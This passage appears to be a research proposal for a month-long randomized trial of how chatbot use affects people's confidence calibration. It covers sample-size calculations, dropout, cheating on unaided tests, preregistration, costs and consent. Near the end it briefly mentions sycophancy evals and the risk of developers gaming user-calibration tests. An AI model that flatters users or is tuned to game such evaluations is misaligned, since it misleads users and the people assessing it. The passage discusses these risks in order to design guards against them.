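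- 20 would be about the person's eight topics, including the four they had not researched.

Questions about settled facts would show whether calibration had changed in general. The researchers would first test the questions on people outside the study, then sort them into sets of equal difficulty and rotate the sets across groups and dates.

Rotation can't work for questions about future events, because each test needs new questions and nobody knows in advance how hard they are. A group's score could rise or fall between tests just because the news became more or less surprising. The researchers should therefore compare groups only on the same date, with everyone's questions drawn from the same pool.

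After these 60 statements, people would judge another 20 with their group's usual tool, or with no tool in the no-AI group. *BallotBot* shows why a study needs both aided and unaided tests. Before California's 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 voters either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it. While they could use these tools, chatbot users were about half as likely as guide users to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, everyone took a similar quiz without either tool, and the two groups scored the same on average. The aided test alone would have made the chatbot's benefit look more lasting than it was.

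People would earn a bonus based on their Brier score. Payment for predictions about future events would wait until the outcomes were known. Nobody would learn the right answers to the other statements until after the last test, because feedback could change calibration.

In about one in ten research sessions, the two AI groups would also do a judge-advisor trial, in which the chatbot's website asks for a probability before and after the chatbot answers. These trials would show whether people's confidence rises more when the chatbot is right than when it is wrong, and whether that changes over the month. Because asking for confidence can change people's answers, a random half of each group would never see these questions.

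### How many people it would take

The main difficulty is the noise in short tests. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the change between two 20-question tests has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.155

or about 15.5 percentage points, even if nothing about the person has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

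*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the change. For a 3-point difference in overconfidence, this gives about 420 people per group.

That is a minimum, because people's true changes will also differ and their confidence ratings will vary over time. The next table is based on the assumptions that these add variation with a standard deviation of 8 points and that a fifth of people drop out. The 8 points is a guess that a pilot study could replace with a measurement.

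| Questions per test | Standard deviation from answer noise, in points | People per group, answer noise only | People per group, with other variation | People to recruit per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15.5 | 419 | 531 | 664 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 210 | 321 | 402 |
| 60 | 8.9 | 140 | 252 | 315 |

With four groups, the study would need about 2,650 people. Combining all 60 statements into one score could cut that by more than half, as the last row shows. But AI might improve calibration on topics people had discussed while worsening it on everything else. A combined score could hide both effects, so it is safer to plan for 20 statements per score.

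A better analysis could also reduce the number of people the study needs. Subtracting a person's first score from their last one adds the noise in the first score to the result. The researchers could instead adjust the last score statistically for the first, which gives a noisy first score less weight. Akbulut's and Kirk's teams both adjusted for starting levels this way. Suppose true overconfidence has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, and each person's stays the same over the month. Scores on two 20-question tests would then have a correlation of about 0.45, and the adjustment would reduce the number of people needed in the first row from 419 to about 305.

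Short tests of reasoning could help a little more, at least for the future events. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) found a correlation of about 0.6 between forecasting accuracy and performance on a selection of quick tests, including number series and vocabulary.

A 3-point difference would mean that, if both groups were equally confident, the more overconfident group would be right about three fewer times in every hundred answers. The number of people needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. Jaidka and colleagues found an immediate gain in discernment of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a study would need nearly 1,700 people per group to detect an effect that small reliably.

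Many existing studies are far too small for this purpose. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared groups similar to those proposed here, with students using ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or nothing. But it had only 123 students, about 31 per group, so a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

### Whether people would stay and follow the rules

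Recent trials suggest that most people would finish a study of this length:

| Trial | People who started | Length | Share who finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 1,107 | Five days | 90% |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated conversations | 1,996 | Four weeks | 91% |
| Kirk and colleagues, one conversation | 1,506 | Follow-up about a month later | 87% |

Regular use is also realistic, since 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It is also possible to wait longer before retesting people. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) retested people two months after a single session, by which time between 8% and 20% of each group had dropped out.

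Getting people to give up AI is harder, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did it for two weeks in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. It could not check accounts with other chatbots, so the researchers relied on what people told them about those.

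In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished followed the rules throughout. If the other 19% had kept using AI as normal, a true effect of 3 points would have appeared as 2.4 points, and a study would need about 50% more people to detect it. The effect would probably shrink less than this, because a single message counted as breaking the rules.

Unexpectedly, people who gave up AI for two weeks were more likely to complete the final survey (about 86%) than people who gave it up for a day (74%). Money is a likely reason, because the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group earned $5.71. Paying all four groups the same would remove that difference. Dropout in the search group would need particular attention, because fewer than half of the people who checked claims for themselves in the fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues came back.

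People might also secretly use a chatbot on the unaided tests. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with the 712,930 research tasks they had submitted on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the tasks, but help was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and the unaided tests would be long and pay for accuracy. The choice of website also matters. In a much smaller set of surveys, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that AI-assisted answers made up less than 10% on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

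Cheating would distort the results most if its rate differed between groups, which is likely when two groups have a chatbot open every day and the others have blocked theirs. If 5% of the ordinary AI group used a chatbot on the unaided test and got 90% right instead of 60%, the group's accuracy would rise by 1.5 points, half the effect the study is designed to detect.

The surest way to prevent cheating is to watch people take the test, as the course staff did in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used a sequence similar to the one proposed here. Only some students could use AI in the first session, and everyone took a test without it about a week later. Supervising 2,650 people four times would cost too much, but the researchers could supervise a random tenth of each group by video. If unsupervised people in the AI groups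 did much better than supervised ones, and the other groups showed no such gap, cheating would be the likely cause.

### What to decide in advance

With four groups, four dates, three kinds of statement and several scores, some comparisons would look significant by chance. The researchers should register one main outcome before they start. The best choice is probably the difference in overconfidence between the ordinary AI group and the group with no AI, measured on settled facts in the unaided test after four weeks. If they instead gave equal weight to three comparisons between groups and tightened the significance threshold to match, they would need about a third more people.

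The researchers would also register accuracy, discrimination and the Brier score as secondary outcomes, to show whether people had learned more or just become more doubtful.

Stating in advance how small an effect would count as negligible would help, as Luettgau and colleagues did when they compared chatbots with search. At the planned size, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out a 3-point effect in either direction, which would be a useful result.

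Random assignment would not reveal which features of the conversations mattered. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, and that people then shape the conversation they get. In the paper's example, a therapist and an internet troll are unlikely to have the same exchange with a deliberately uncivil chatbot. If people whose chatbot hedged a lot were well calibrated, they may have got more hedges because they asked more careful questions. To learn whether hedging helped, the researchers would have to compare the two AI groups as a whole, or randomly vary the wording within the judge-advisor trials.

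### Cheaper substitutes

Conversation logs cover far more people than an experiment could, but they don't show what people believe. A user who writes "thanks, that makes sense" may be 60% sure or 99% sure, and the log won't record whether they were still sure a month later. Heavy users also differ from light users in other ways. In the California study, people who used the chatbot more between the two quizzes did better on the second, but that may be because they were more interested in the referendum.

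Asking people to donate their logs and take tests could fill some of these gaps, but not everyone will agree. Of 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to one project, 425 later shared their research records with Sehgal and colleagues.

Simulated users are even cheaper, and nobody is harmed if a simulated conversation goes badly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become unrealistic over long periods, can reproduce stereotypes about the people they imitate, and can't reveal risks missing from the model's training data. A more basic problem for calibration is that nobody has measured how real people's confidence changes over a month, so researchers can't check whether a simulated user's confidence changes realistically. Simulations are still useful for testing the website and the analysis before real people take part.

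An encouragement design is a more serious alternative. Researchers randomly offer some people access to an AI tool, or a reason to use it, and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Nobody is told what to use or has to give up a tool they rely on, and people use the AI as they normally would. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which 80% of the people who registered for an AI research tool got immediate access and the rest got none.

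This design needs a large sample because encouragement changes only some people's behaviour. If it raises the share of people who use a chatbot from 60% to 80%, a 3-point effect on the fifth whose behaviour changes appears as a 0.6-point difference between the groups. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.6 points takes about 10,500 people per group, compared with about 420 for 3 points.

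Most universities couldn't run such a study, but an AI company could make its chatbot express doubt more clearly to a random sample of users, then pay some of them and some of its other users to take calibration tests. This would be a good test of the modified chatbot under normal conditions, though it wouldn't show how either version compares with using no AI.

Developers could also test the model directly, without users. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public "epistemic virtue evals", which would score AI systems on qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to sycophancy. One test would apply a proper scoring rule to a model's stated probabilities. Another would vary the user's apparent opinion and check whether the model's answer changes. Developers could run such tests on every new release without waiting for a month-long trial to finish.

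The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated model can still have badly calibrated readers. Quick tests of models would work best combined with trials on people, which would show which of the tests predict what happens to users. The trials would need to cover several models, since two AI groups are too few to establish a pattern.

### Cost, consent and training to the test

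Each person would spend about eight hours on the study, half on tests and half on the weekly sessions. At the $20 an hour that Akbulut and colleagues paid, each person would receive $160. Zhao and colleagues offered people $40 a week to give up AI, which would add $160 over four weeks. Paying every group the same to limit uneven dropout would bring the total for 2,656 people to about $850,000, before accuracy bonuses, staff and software. Keeping only the ordinary AI and no-AI groups would halve the bill and still answer the main question, but it couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of researching the topics.

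Taking AI away from people who depend on it could harm their work or cause them stress. Because of this risk, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of 11 workers who went without AI for four days, told participants in advance that they could quit at any time. But Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made no significant difference to people's emotional state or the hours they worked, and that people became slightly less lonely.

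But those participants had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who would suffer most from losing it would probably refuse. Their absence would make the study easier to justify but limit its findings, because the people who depend most on AI may be those whose calibration it has changed most. They would be missing from every group, since the researchers would have to recruit people before assigning them.

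Privacy is harder to protect in this study than in a single session, because people who use a chatbot freely for a month will tell it about their health, families and employers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly rather than once, since people can't know at the start what they will disclose. The researchers could also let people delete any conversation before anyone reads it. The main comparison uses only the test answers, so deletions would weaken the analysis of the conversations but wouldn't affect the main result.

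If calibration tests on users became a standard measure, developers would train models to do well on them. Mitchell and colleagues want something like this, with developers using long-term effects on users to guide training. This would be better than training for immediate approval. But a developer who rewarded a model only for reducing overconfidence could produce a chatbot that makes people doubt even well-founded beliefs.

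Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods periodically so that developers can't tailor their models to a fixed test. For tests on users, an independent group could also keep the questions secret and buy access to the public version of the chatbot. A developer would then find it hard to raise the scores for accuracy, discrimination and calibration together without helping users. The easiest remaining way to game the tests would be to guess which subjects they cover and train the model to teach those especially well, which is a reason to draw the questions from as many subjects as possible.
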